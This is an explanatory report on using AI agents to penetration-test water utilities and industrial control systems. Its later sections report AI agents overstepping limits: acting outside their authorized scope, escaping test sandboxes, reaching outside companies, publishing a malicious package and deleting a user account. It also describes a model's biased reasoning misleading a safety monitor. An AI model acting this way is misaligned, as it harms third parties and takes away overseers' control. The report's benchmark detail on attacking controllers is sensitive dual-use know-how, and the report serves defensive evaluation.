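On August 31, 2026, after a series of attacks on water systems in at least 12 states, the White House and Texas launched Project Watershed 250. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, and Texas Cyber Command, a state agency created in 2025, oversee the project, with the EPA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as partners. Firms including Microsoft, Google, Palo Alto Networks, the AI company Reflection AI and the industrial security company Dragos volunteer their services. Utilities pay nothing, according to Route Fifty's *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (2026).

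The pilot is due to last six months, which would take it to the end of February 2027. The White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, gave that length at the launch, although Cybersecurity Dive described it in September as a 60-day pilot. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, so the pilot can probably test only a small share of them in either period.

Cairncross said at the launch that companies would provide "red teaming that tests utilities' current defenses" and AI tools for the utilities' defenders. According to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, the pilot will provide assessments, hands-on help with repairs and new defensive measures. The organizers did not say whether red teams or AI tools would connect to live PLCs, and they announced no rules of engagement for such work.

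Those descriptions could fit very different tests. A red team might only send deceptive emails to the billing office, or it might also follow the route from the office to the engineering workstation. An AI tool might only sort alerts, or it might scan the control network to list what is on it. Following that route or scanning the control network would carry the hazards that Duggan described in 2005. The announcements don't make clear whether an AI agent is attacking live water equipment in Texas. A utility that joins should therefore ask each company for a written scope that also covers its defensive tools.

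Cairncross said in September that his office would soon extend the Texas pilot program to other sectors, so the rules that companies and utilities work out there may become the model for power plants or pipelines.

### CISA's red team at a water utility

On August 25, 2026, CISA published an account of two red team exercises it had run at the same time with similar methods, one on a government organization and the other on a live water and wastewater utility. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that both organizations, which CISA did not name, had asked for the tests.

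At the government organization, the team found a web application that still had its default password and used it to send phishing emails from an internal address. The emails gave the team access to four workstations. A misconfigured certificate service then let an ordinary user obtain an administrator's identity. The defenders faced thousands of false alarms and never recognized the attack. To check that they were still undetected, the testers read the security staff's email and recorded their keystrokes and screens (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*).

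The water utility responded much faster. Three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the defenders isolated their computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. So the exercise could continue, the utility's trusted agents, who knew of the test and acted as a control team, gave the testers a computer with the access they would have had if undetected. Testers call this an assumed breach, and it serves the same purpose as a leg-up in TIBER-EU.

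From that computer, the testers found an unencrypted password and used it to take over the system that manages the utility's user accounts. They also reached a bastion host, a heavily protected gateway computer, in the buffer network next to the control network. The bastion host had no outgoing internet connection, so the testers' program could not run, and the defenders isolated the machine. The testers had found a path toward the control network but did not get into it.

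The water utility stopped the original attack and lost control of its accounts only after it had let the testers in. Both news headlines are therefore fair, the one in which the utility passes and the one in which CISA fully compromises it. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) credits the quick response to defenders who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, rather than to a bigger budget. The utility volunteered for the test, so it is probably better prepared than most, and its result does not indicate how a typical utility would do.

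The testers also changed a live system, the utility's cloud service. They re-enabled a disabled account and added a secret key to an application, and could then read every employee's mailbox from the public internet. Until someone removed the key, a real intruder who obtained it could have done the same. A rule that classed the whole exercise as a search for weaknesses would not have covered these changes.

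In an earlier exercise at another critical infrastructure organization, CISA's testers got further into the control systems and compromised an operator screen for OT (CISA, 2024). Human red teams can thus reach a point where one click would have a physical effect, and they rely on their rules and their own judgment not to click.

### What each sector permits on live systems

| Sector | Required test | What the rules allow on a live system |
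|---|---|---|
| Power: control centers of large grid operators | Active vulnerability assessment every 36 months, on a replica or the live system | Scans that minimize adverse effects; the standard does not require exploits |
| Finance: designated EU institutions | Red team exercise every three years | Exploits and controlled changes, under a control team |
| Water: US systems serving more than 3,300 people | Risk assessment every five years | No specific federal testing rule; the owner decides |

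Some of the difference between finance and the other two sectors is justified, because controllers are more fragile than a bank's servers and may fail long before the tester reaches any flag. Applying TIBER-EU's live-system requirement to a waterworks would therefore be a mistake. CIP-010 suits control equipment better because it lets the owner test either a replica or the live system, but an owner who chooses the live system needs more specific limits than the standard provides.

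Water has the fewest testing rules because its equipment is at least as fragile as the grid's and its owners have the least money to find out how fragile, the opposite of the situation in finance. With no rule in place, a small utility can let an agent onto its control network without outside review of the plan.

Several practices from finance would still work well with an AI tester, including flags, which are precise goals that give the agent a clear point to stop. At the example utility, the flag could be to read the chlorine set point from the engineering workstation's saved files. This would prove that the agent had reached the workstation, and the agent wouldn't have to send anything to PLC 2.

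A leg-up would reduce risk as well as save time. An agent that starts from the billing clerk's computer has to explore the office network and may try passwords on dozens of machines. If the control team instead gives it an account on the remote access server, it has one buffer network to search and far fewer chances to touch something by accident. The utility would learn less about its email defenses, but it can test those separately at much lower risk.

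Restoration may be easier with an AI agent. Human testers forget to write down some of the accounts they create and keys they add during 12 weeks of work. An agent's harness can log every command automatically, so the control team could use the log to list the changes to undo, provided the agent can't edit it.

Secrecy carries over less well to tests run by agents. A covert test depends on the defenders to notice a harmful attack or on the control team to halt it, and both work at human speed. At the water utility, the quickest response took two minutes and the slowest took 20. An agent running a command every five seconds would have sent 24 commands before the first computer went offline and 240 before the last. That risk may be acceptable on an office network in order to learn how the defenders react, but on a control network one message can stop a PLC, so the operators should know when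 the agent is running and have someone watching the pumps.

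## How well can AI agents carry out a penetration test?

An AI agent can find and exploit weaknesses on an ordinary office network about as well as a good professional. In laboratory tests, agents have also broken into industrial control networks and moved machinery. These tests did not measure how often an agent disrupts control equipment that people depend on, which the owner of a power station or waterworks most needs to know.

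### A live university network

The most direct comparison with human testers comes from Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They let ten professionals and several AI agents attack a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in daily use. Most ran Unix-type systems, but there were also a few Windows computers and various embedded devices. Each professional received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours.

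The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. In ARTEMIS, a language model acting as supervisor keeps a task list and starts sub-agents, each working on a single task, such as probing one server. A separate module writes each sub-agent's instructions, including the tools it will probably need and the behavior expected of it. Before ARTEMIS submits a weakness, a triage module checks that the weakness is in scope and new, then tries to reproduce the attack. When the supervisor ends a session, the harness summarizes the work, clears the model's context and starts a new session, so ARTEMIS can run for many hours.

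ARTEMIS ran as many as eight sub-agents at once. One of the professionals noted a promising server but never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS would have sent a sub-agent there immediately.

Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and its severity. Lin and colleagues ran ARTEMIS in two configurations and counted the first ten hours of each run. Some of their results were:

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
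|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Next professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with a mix of models came second overall, with nine valid findings. The harness made a large difference. With the same model, GPT-5, ARTEMIS beat five of the ten professionals, OpenAI's coding harness Codex beat two, and the research harness CyAgent beat none. Claude Code refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same model without a refusal. An owner therefore has to evaluate the complete product, and do so again when the vendor changes the model or the harness.

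The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because each configuration ran only once and the highest-scoring professional had studied the university's public systems before the test. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually takes one to two weeks. The IT department knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked, so the study did not measure whether an agent can get past defenders.

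The ARTEMIS configuration that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the $60 for a professional. The $18 an hour given in the study's summary is for the GPT-5 configuration, which finished in the middle of the field.

Two people watched every agent. A member of the research team monitored its commands and could end the session, while someone from the IT department watched the network for signs of trouble. They could kill the agent's process, shut down the machine it ran on or cut that machine's connection. Lin and colleagues observed no unsafe or out-of-scope action, but Yu and colleagues found out-of-scope testing in their experiment. One person probably could not follow eight sub-agents closely enough to stop a harmful command before it ran.

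### False alarms and missed weaknesses

Lin and colleagues rejected two of the eleven findings from the better configuration of ARTEMIS and five of the eleven from the GPT-5 configuration, including one duplicate. They rejected two of the 71 findings from the ten professionals, also including one duplicate. The agents clearly had a higher rate of false alarms, but the exact rate is uncertain. Nine valid findings out of eleven are compatible with a long-run share of valid findings anywhere from about 48% to 98%.

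In one false alarm, ARTEMIS tried a default password, received the standard code for a successful request, and reported that it had logged in. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have seen at once.

ARTEMIS worked through text commands, which also caused it to miss things. Eight of the ten professionals found they could control a Windows computer through a web page meant for remote administration. ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same page and moved on. Text commands helped on an older server. Modern browsers refused to load its outdated login page, so the professionals gave up, while both configurations of ARTEMIS got in. People and agents missed different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both.

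When the researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty was therefore recognizing a weakness, and it could usually carry out the attack once it knew what to look for.

False findings and missed findings both do more harm on a control network. If an agent wrongly reports that PLC 1 at the example utility accepts a default password, an engineer may have to run the pumps by hand for an afternoon while checking. If the agent misses a real default password, the utility may take the clean report as proof that the controller is safe.

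ARTEMIS filters out false alarms in the usual way, by reproducing an attack before reporting it, so it attacks the target at least twice. That rarely matters on a web server, but each run risks crashing a fragile controller. For findings on controllers, the agent should do the second run on a spare device of the same model.

### Simulated networks and plants

Newer models have overtaken those in ARTEMIS, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tracks this progress on two simulated networks. The institute is a government body and doesn't sell security products.

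One simulated corporate attack used to test AI models has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. With the same computing budget, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A tenfold larger budget improved results by up to 59%, with no extra skill needed from the person running the model. A few months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

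Progress came later on the institute's simulated industrial attack, which has seven steps. The best models up to February 2026 completed at most 1.4 steps on average. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, the institute reported on May 13 that Mythos had become the first model to complete the attack, in about three of ten attempts.

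In their earlier unsuccessful attempts, Mythos and GPT-5.5 failed on the office computers they had to cross first, not on the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. An owner who gives an agent a leg-up in the form of a login on the remote access server removes the part of the attack that stopped these models. The limits on the control network need to be ready before the agent receives that login.

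Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center, used an agent for a narrower job, imitating known attackers on a simulated water treatment plant. Its researchers wanted to improve the plant's defenses and then repeat the same attack to see whether the changes worked. They built a harness that turned plain-language instructions into a chain of attack steps. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the laboratory estimates that the agent took three hours to reconstruct an attack, work that would have taken a person several weeks. The laboratory did not test the agent against a person. The work dates from summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model.

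In one run, a tool the researchers had supplied for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, so the agent switched to another known method and carried on. Anthropic describes this as resourcefulness, which is accurate for a simulation. On a live plant, however, the owner may have approved the supplied tool after checking its effects, and would know nothing about the substitute.

### Real industrial equipment in isolation

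*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on real equipment at a laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. Booz Allen, a US consulting company and government contractor, had built a mock factory from hundreds of devices, including controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The laboratory was isolated from outside networks. The AI models received only the network boundaries and had no engineering documents or advice about industrial equipment.

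*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI agents met every objective in all eight scenarios. In the last scenario, a model found a robotic arm, gained administrator control and moved it. In one run, a model was acting inside the control network just over 16 minutes after breaking through the outer defenses. The slowest response at a water utility tested by CISA took longer than that, so even an alert team might have been too late.

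The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. Their advantage was speed, because one run combined work that used to take several specialists days. Firewalls and other defenses slowed them down but often did not stop them. Some of the equipment's built-in protections worked, at least for a time. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in another run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

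A model also reached a gateway with open connections to fourteen control devices. From there, it could have sent them commands while showing false readings on the operators' screens. Someone supervising a live test from those screens could therefore see normal readings while the plant was failing. The supervisor needs at least one measurement that does not pass through the system under attack, such as a separate pressure gauge or a water sample.

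In another scenario, a model correctly labeled a protective relay as safety-critical. It still treated the relay as a target and worked out how to impersonate the device that the relay was trying to contact. An owner therefore cannot assume that an agent will leave a device alone just because it has labeled the device safety-critical.

Booz Allen's test required the models to pause for a person's approval before any physical action. The 16 minutes therefore measure how quickly a model reached the control network, and are little evidence of what it would do there without supervision. Meeting eight objectives also doesn't show that a model can meet them reliably. In the British simulation, the model that completed the industrial attack three times failed about seven other times.

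An earlier Booz Allen test ranked 18 models by their ability to break into a network. Only Claude Mythos finished the attack, but an inexpensive harness then helped other models catch up (Constantin, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, 2026). Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that the risk depends on the combination of model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' findings at the university.

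### A destroyed controller

Forescout, which sells security for industrial networks, obtained a much less impressive result on a single device. Its researchers already had a working attack on one programmable logic controller (PLC) from the German manufacturer WAGO and wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Water utilities, among others, use such controllers (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). Claude had analysis tools, a copy of the controller's firmware and a physical controller to attack.

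The agent needed a great deal of help. It pursued false leads and studied unrelated code, and a researcher had to redirect it and supply missing information. The final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. Once the attack worked, the agent produced two harmless demonstrations of it within 12 minutes. Forescout concedes that its researcher could arguably have done the same work faster and more cheaply without AI, and without losing the controller.

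The researchers then asked the agent to develop the attack into a program for operating the controller remotely. While the agent was testing versions of that program, one of them wrote to the controller's permanent memory and destroyed the controller. The agent was doing what the researchers had asked. The OECD's database of AI incidents lists the case as *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026).

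Forescout considers the more immediate risk to be "an authorized agent taking the wrong action on a physical system". It lost one controller this way in its own laboratory test. At the example utility, the same mistake on PLC 2 would leave the town without automatic chlorine control until engineers had found, programmed and installed a replacement, because a restart would not restore the controller.

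A successful command can also have less effect than it appears to. *PLCBench* (2026) connects real controllers to simulated physical processes to test whether an agent's changes last. An agent may write a valid value that has nothing to do with the process, or the control program may overwrite the value in its next cycle. If an agent changes a pump setting and the controller restores it a tenth of a second later, the agent's log shows a success even though the pump never changes speed. Owners need to compare the agent's log with measurements of the equipment before deciding whether a test did any harm or proved anything.

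### Attack plans on paper

Frenos, another security company, tested only whether models could plan an attack. It gave ten models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps toward a set objective. The models attempted 2,520 complete plans. Sabin reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts.

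The other models did far worse. Three that Frenos classed as frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Among models with freely available weights, the strongest foreign one reached 36.2% and the strongest American one 5.2%. Frenos did not name any of these models, so an owner cannot use the results to choose one. Frenos said that its harness was fairly simple and that a better one could have raised the scores.

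A correct plan can still fail when an agent carries it out. A model might plan to log in to the workstation with an engineer's password and load a new program into PLC 2. On the real network, the password might have expired, or the agent's first scan might crash the PLC before the agent can log in. A 90% success rate at planning doesn't measure how often such problems occur, because planning never touches the equipment.

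### Who is reporting these results?

Most of the evidence about industrial systems comes from companies that benefit if AI attackers seem fast and capable. Booz Allen sells Vellox Striker, a product that imitates AI attackers. The company's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* promotes it with a test in which an automated attacker took over a network in six minutes, while a security team needed 45 minutes to get a response approved. Booz Allen also advertised a defensive product in the announcement of its model ranking, and it sells security assessments of industrial networks, according to its page *OT Cybersecurity for Business*. Anthropic published the Pacific Northwest result and sells the model the laboratory used.

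The academic study has some commercial ties too. Several of its researchers worked at Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems, and OpenAI gave the project money without conditions. But Lin and colleagues published a list of every finding, including the rejected ones, and anyone can download and try ARTEMIS. Among the company results, only Forescout's includes comparable detail about failures. Forescout has an interest in warning about AI attacks, yet it reported that the agent was slow, expensive and destructive, which makes its account more credible.

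The British government's tests broadly support the companies' claims, since within a few months models went from barely starting an industrial attack to completing one. The tests give less support to the idea that agents succeed routinely. An owner considering an AI tester can reasonably conclude that current agents can reach a control network but won't always do so, and that a vendor's best run is a poor guide to the average one.

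### What defenders gain

Agents are most clearly useful on office networks, where they can check thousands of machines for default passwords, outdated programs and files that anyone can read. At the university, the agents did this work systematically and did not forget a lead. The example utility could search its office network with an agent every month and pay a person once a year to look for what the agent misses.

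Attack plans are useful because they require no contact with the equipment. A utility could give an agent its network diagrams and settings files and ask for possible routes to the PLCs. Engineers could then close the obvious routes and test the doubtful ones on a replica. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US Energy Department officials say that AI is already helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another.

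Agents are also useful for repeating tests. A utility that pays for a human red team exercise may not be able to afford another after fixing the problems. With an agent and a simulated plant like Pacific Northwest's, it could repeat the attack after every change.

These benefits require someone who can act on the results. A small utility with no security staff would struggle to tell which two of eleven findings were false alarms, and would still have to fix the other nine.

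### Disruption of live control equipment

The tests differ most in what an agent's mistake could have damaged:

| Test | What the agent attacked | What a mistake could have damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A live university network | Services for students and staff |
| Booz Allen | Real industrial equipment, isolated | Laboratory equipment |
| Forescout | One real controller | The controller, which the agent destroyed |
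| Pacific Northwest | A simulated water plant | The simulation |
| Frenos | Written information | Nothing |

Only the university network had real users, and it could tolerate aggressive testing. The professionals were allowed to restart machines if an attack required it, as long as they told the university when a service did not come back. ARTEMIS began with ping sweeps, the same action that set off the robotic arm in Duggan's account. A professional with a similar strategy scanned the network at Nmap's fastest setting. Neither method caused visible trouble there, but both would be reckless on a network of old controllers.

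Ho's pilot on a simulated water plant is closer to the measurement owners need, but a simulation may not reproduce the hangs and late control cycles of real devices.

A better test would put an agent on a replica with real controllers, repeat the attack many times and record every hang, late cycle and unsafe value. After eight runs without a disruption, the true disruption rate could still be as high as 31% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 such runs, the upper limit would be about 1%. At that limit, a utility that ran the agent every month would face roughly an 11% chance of a disruption in a year, assuming that its live network behaved like the replica.

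## Do AI agents stay within scope?

AI agents often attack machines outside their written scope, even with a person working beside them. In 2026, agents also entered the systems of outside companies during tests of their hacking ability. Newer models do this less often in simulations, but nobody has measured how often they would do it in a supervised test of a utility.

### Forty testers, with and without an agent

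The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Yu and colleagues, who paired 40 testers by experience and randomly chose one in each pair to be allowed an AI agent. All of them then spent eight hours attacking identical copies of an isolated network under the same written scope. At first they could reach only the outer part of the network. Those who broke through it found internal networks, some of which were off limits.

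The researchers searched screen recordings and agent logs for out-of-scope actions. They counted each operation on a forbidden machine as one action, and each scan of a forbidden network as one action no matter how many machines it contacted. They also ran the same agent once on its own.

| | Testers with an agent | Testers without | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Runs with an out-of-scope action | 15 | 2 | 1 |
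| Out-of-scope actions, total | 505 | 8 | 73 |
| Out-of-scope actions, median per run | 5.5 | 0 | 73 |
| Runs with a finding on an internal machine | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Valid findings, average per run | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |

The published p-value of 0.00098 implies that in 14 of the 20 pairs only the tester with the agent went out of scope, and in one pair only the tester without it did. If agents made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 1,000 experiments.

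The total of 505 out-of-scope actions is less reliable than the count of 15 testers who took them, because four testers took 87% of them. Those four took between 85 and 133 each, and the other eleven took 65 between them. When the researchers left out the four and their partners, 11 of the remaining 16 testers with an agent had still left the scope, compared with 2 of the 16 without one.

Testers with an agent took 63 times as many out-of-scope actions as testers without one, probably in part because they did more work. They made nearly three times as many valid findings and reached internal machines about four times as often, so they came across more forbidden machines. But a 63-fold difference is far more than the extra work would explain. The agent running alone took 73 out-of-scope actions without getting a foothold on any internal machine.

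Sixteen of the 20 testers who worked with an agent had fewer out-of-scope actions than the agent did alone. The testers may have restrained it, but the agent ran alone only once, so the comparison is weak. The experiment also used only one model, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refuses authorized hacking tasks. A different model might stay within scope more or less often.

An owner who banned agents because of these results would miss many weaknesses. As a group, testers with an agent found 104 distinct weaknesses, and those without one found 62. But a tester without an agent had the highest individual score, and the unaided group found 16 weaknesses that the other group missed.

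### A choice from a menu

All 20 testers with an agent gave it the scope at the start. In one run, the tester asked the agent to check the connection to two permitted networks. The agent found a third network, which was off limits, and tested that too without further instruction. In another run, the agent refused to test networks outside the written scope but did so later in the same session.

The agent gave a third tester a list of possible next steps, one of which was to test a forbidden network. The tester picked that option, and the agent treated the choice as authorization. It kept going even after noting that the network was missing from the original scope. A tester cannot extend the scope alone, and this one may not have noticed that the option went outside it.

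Yu and colleagues classified all 1,131 occasions on which testers intervened. When testers stepped in on their own initiative, 39% of their messages restricted or stopped the agent, compared with 7% when they were answering a question from the agent. More than half of those answers chose the next step, and about a quarter approved a proposed action. So when an agent stops to ask what to attack next, its supervisor can refuse but seldom does. One tester did forbid some out-of-scope targets that the agent had proposed, and the agent left them alone.

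Out-of-scope actions are also hard to find afterwards. The 20 runs with an agent left 2,250 log files and other records, and the evidence for a single finding was often spread across several. One tester's report gave the wrong address for a machine from which the agent had extracted passwords. An owner who wants to know which machines an agent touched needs the logs as well as the report.

### What practitioners report

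Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, 159 of whom had used language models for it in the past year. Those users could name up to two problems that they met most often. The answers depended on how much they delegated:

| Main way of using the model | Users | Named departures from scope or safety limits |
|---|---|---|
| Help with small, local tasks | 18 | 6% |
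| Handing over parts of the test | 27 | 26% |
| Deciding each step together | 54 | 17% |
| Setting a goal and letting the model plan and act | 60 | 43% |

This was the most common problem among the 60 who set only a goal. One of them explained that limits may get lost when the software compresses a long session to fit the model's memory, and that the model may not follow them consistently even when they remain.

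Most respondents (85%) would keep a person involved even if an AI could do all the technical work. About two thirds of them gave control of risks and safety limits as a reason. The survey measured only opinions, and from a narrow sample. The respondents were volunteers, nearly all answered from addresses in mainland China, and more than a third did not work in security. Still, their answers fit the experiment, in which the agent had more chances to stray from scope when it worked longer and more independently.

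### Four kinds of failure

An agent can act out of scope for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose the example water utility lets an agent test only its buffer network, at addresses 10.2.0.0 to 10.2.0.255.

| Failure | Example at the utility |
|---|---|
| Wrong boundary set by people | An engineer types 10.3 instead of 10.2, and the agent attacks the control network as instructed |
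| False belief about authorization | The agent finds the website where customers pay their bills and assumes that the utility owns it, although an outside company hosts it |
| Forgotten instructions | The agent avoids the control network for three hours, then scans it after the harness has shortened the record of the session |
| Knowing overreach | The agent notes that the control network is off limits and scans it anyway, because it cannot reach its goal otherwise |

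Correcting the typed address would fix only the engineer's mistake. A reminder could help an agent that has forgotten its instructions, including when they are still in the model's input but no longer affect what it does. It would do little about an agent that disregards them.

A false belief about authorization best explains the menu case in the experiment. The agent that first refused to test forbidden networks and later tested them seems more likely to have forgotten its instructions. The published examples do not show how many of the 505 actions were of each kind.

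### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models entered the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published six weeks later, adds a fourth incident and examines what the models appeared to believe.

All four happened in capture-the-flag tests that one outside partner, Irregular, built with fictional targets. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. Anthropic had also left off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do.

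| Model | What it reached | How it described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it published a malicious package; a security company's database | Simulated | Time ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; it downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
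| An internal research model | One outside company's system | Simulated, and later real | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An outside party's machine and one person's personal information | Part of the exercise | It used up its computing budget |

Fifteen outside systems installed the package that Mythos 5 published. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that examine new software. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

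Nobody noticed these incidents while they were happening. Anthropic began to search its records on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified the first three cases by the next day. By July 30 it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The search missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

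In two of the incidents, the assigned task had become impossible. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty, the model quit every time within four steps of losing its target. An agent on a utility's network should also be able to report that it cannot finish.

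### What did the models know?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' judgment. In September it withdrew the claim that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. It had relied too heavily on their reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts.

The later analysis used replays, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the record, change something and observe what it does next. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted only about 1% that way. At one point it reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it had reached was probably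 simulated.

When the evidence was more realistic, Mythos 5 mentioned more often that the target might be real, but its actions did not clearly change. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told plainly that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. This behavior is hard to classify because the model stated a false belief, but kept it against strong evidence and acted much the same when the evidence got stronger. The model may have knowingly overreached, but Anthropic's attempts to read its internal activity support that explanation only weakly.

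Opus 4.7 is a clearer case of false belief about authorization. Its reasoning described the target as a real website with real users. When researchers interrupted replays to ask whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. Changing the record at the point where the model first found the company gave these results:

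| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 went on to engage the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real and years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A direct message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The research model was also mistaken. It thought its neighbors on the network were targets meant for other contestants. It stopped on its own, but that may have been luck, since it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

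Another set of replays measured how quickly an instruction loses its effect. Shortly before Mythos 5 took a harmful action, the researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it read, in 55% when it had taken one more step since, and in 40% when it had taken three. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth followed the same pattern. The models in these replays had already committed to a course of action, so a scope stated at the outset may hold better. But an agent in an eight-hour test takes thousands of steps after reading its rules, and this reminder weakened within three.

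An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead its supervisor. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to an automated monitor that normally looks for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Supervisors should therefore look at an agent's actions before reading its explanation.

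### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused its tests and built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also says that partners who test its models with reduced safeguards should check before each test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution and name the permitted targets and actions.

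The company now wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If a description is wrong, the agent has no rule for that situation. At the example utility, the instruction "Do not contact the control network" would still apply if the agent found a route there, but the description "The control network is not reachable" would be useless.

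Anthropic also believes it made a mistake in training Mythos 5. It had developed exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, but left them out of the final version, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. A version trained with a broader set of these exercises showed less biased reasoning in simulations.

### OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They then accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In Anthropic's tests, people had left a connection open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models got past a barrier meant to contain them. That makes it more plausible that the models knowingly exceeded their scope, although breaking out does not by itself prove that a model understood the barrier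 as a prohibition.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records and strengthen its test environments. Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the attack, in which it gave models an impossible task and told them explicitly that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. Training that rewards a model for finishing by any means can therefore make this kind of attack more likely, though the result does not establish what caused OpenAI's incident.

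In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach alone does not show whether the agent misunderstood its permission or ignored it.

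### The British institute's test

The *Incident Report* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026 covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do. It did not tell the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought models with safety training would need such instructions.

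Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none.

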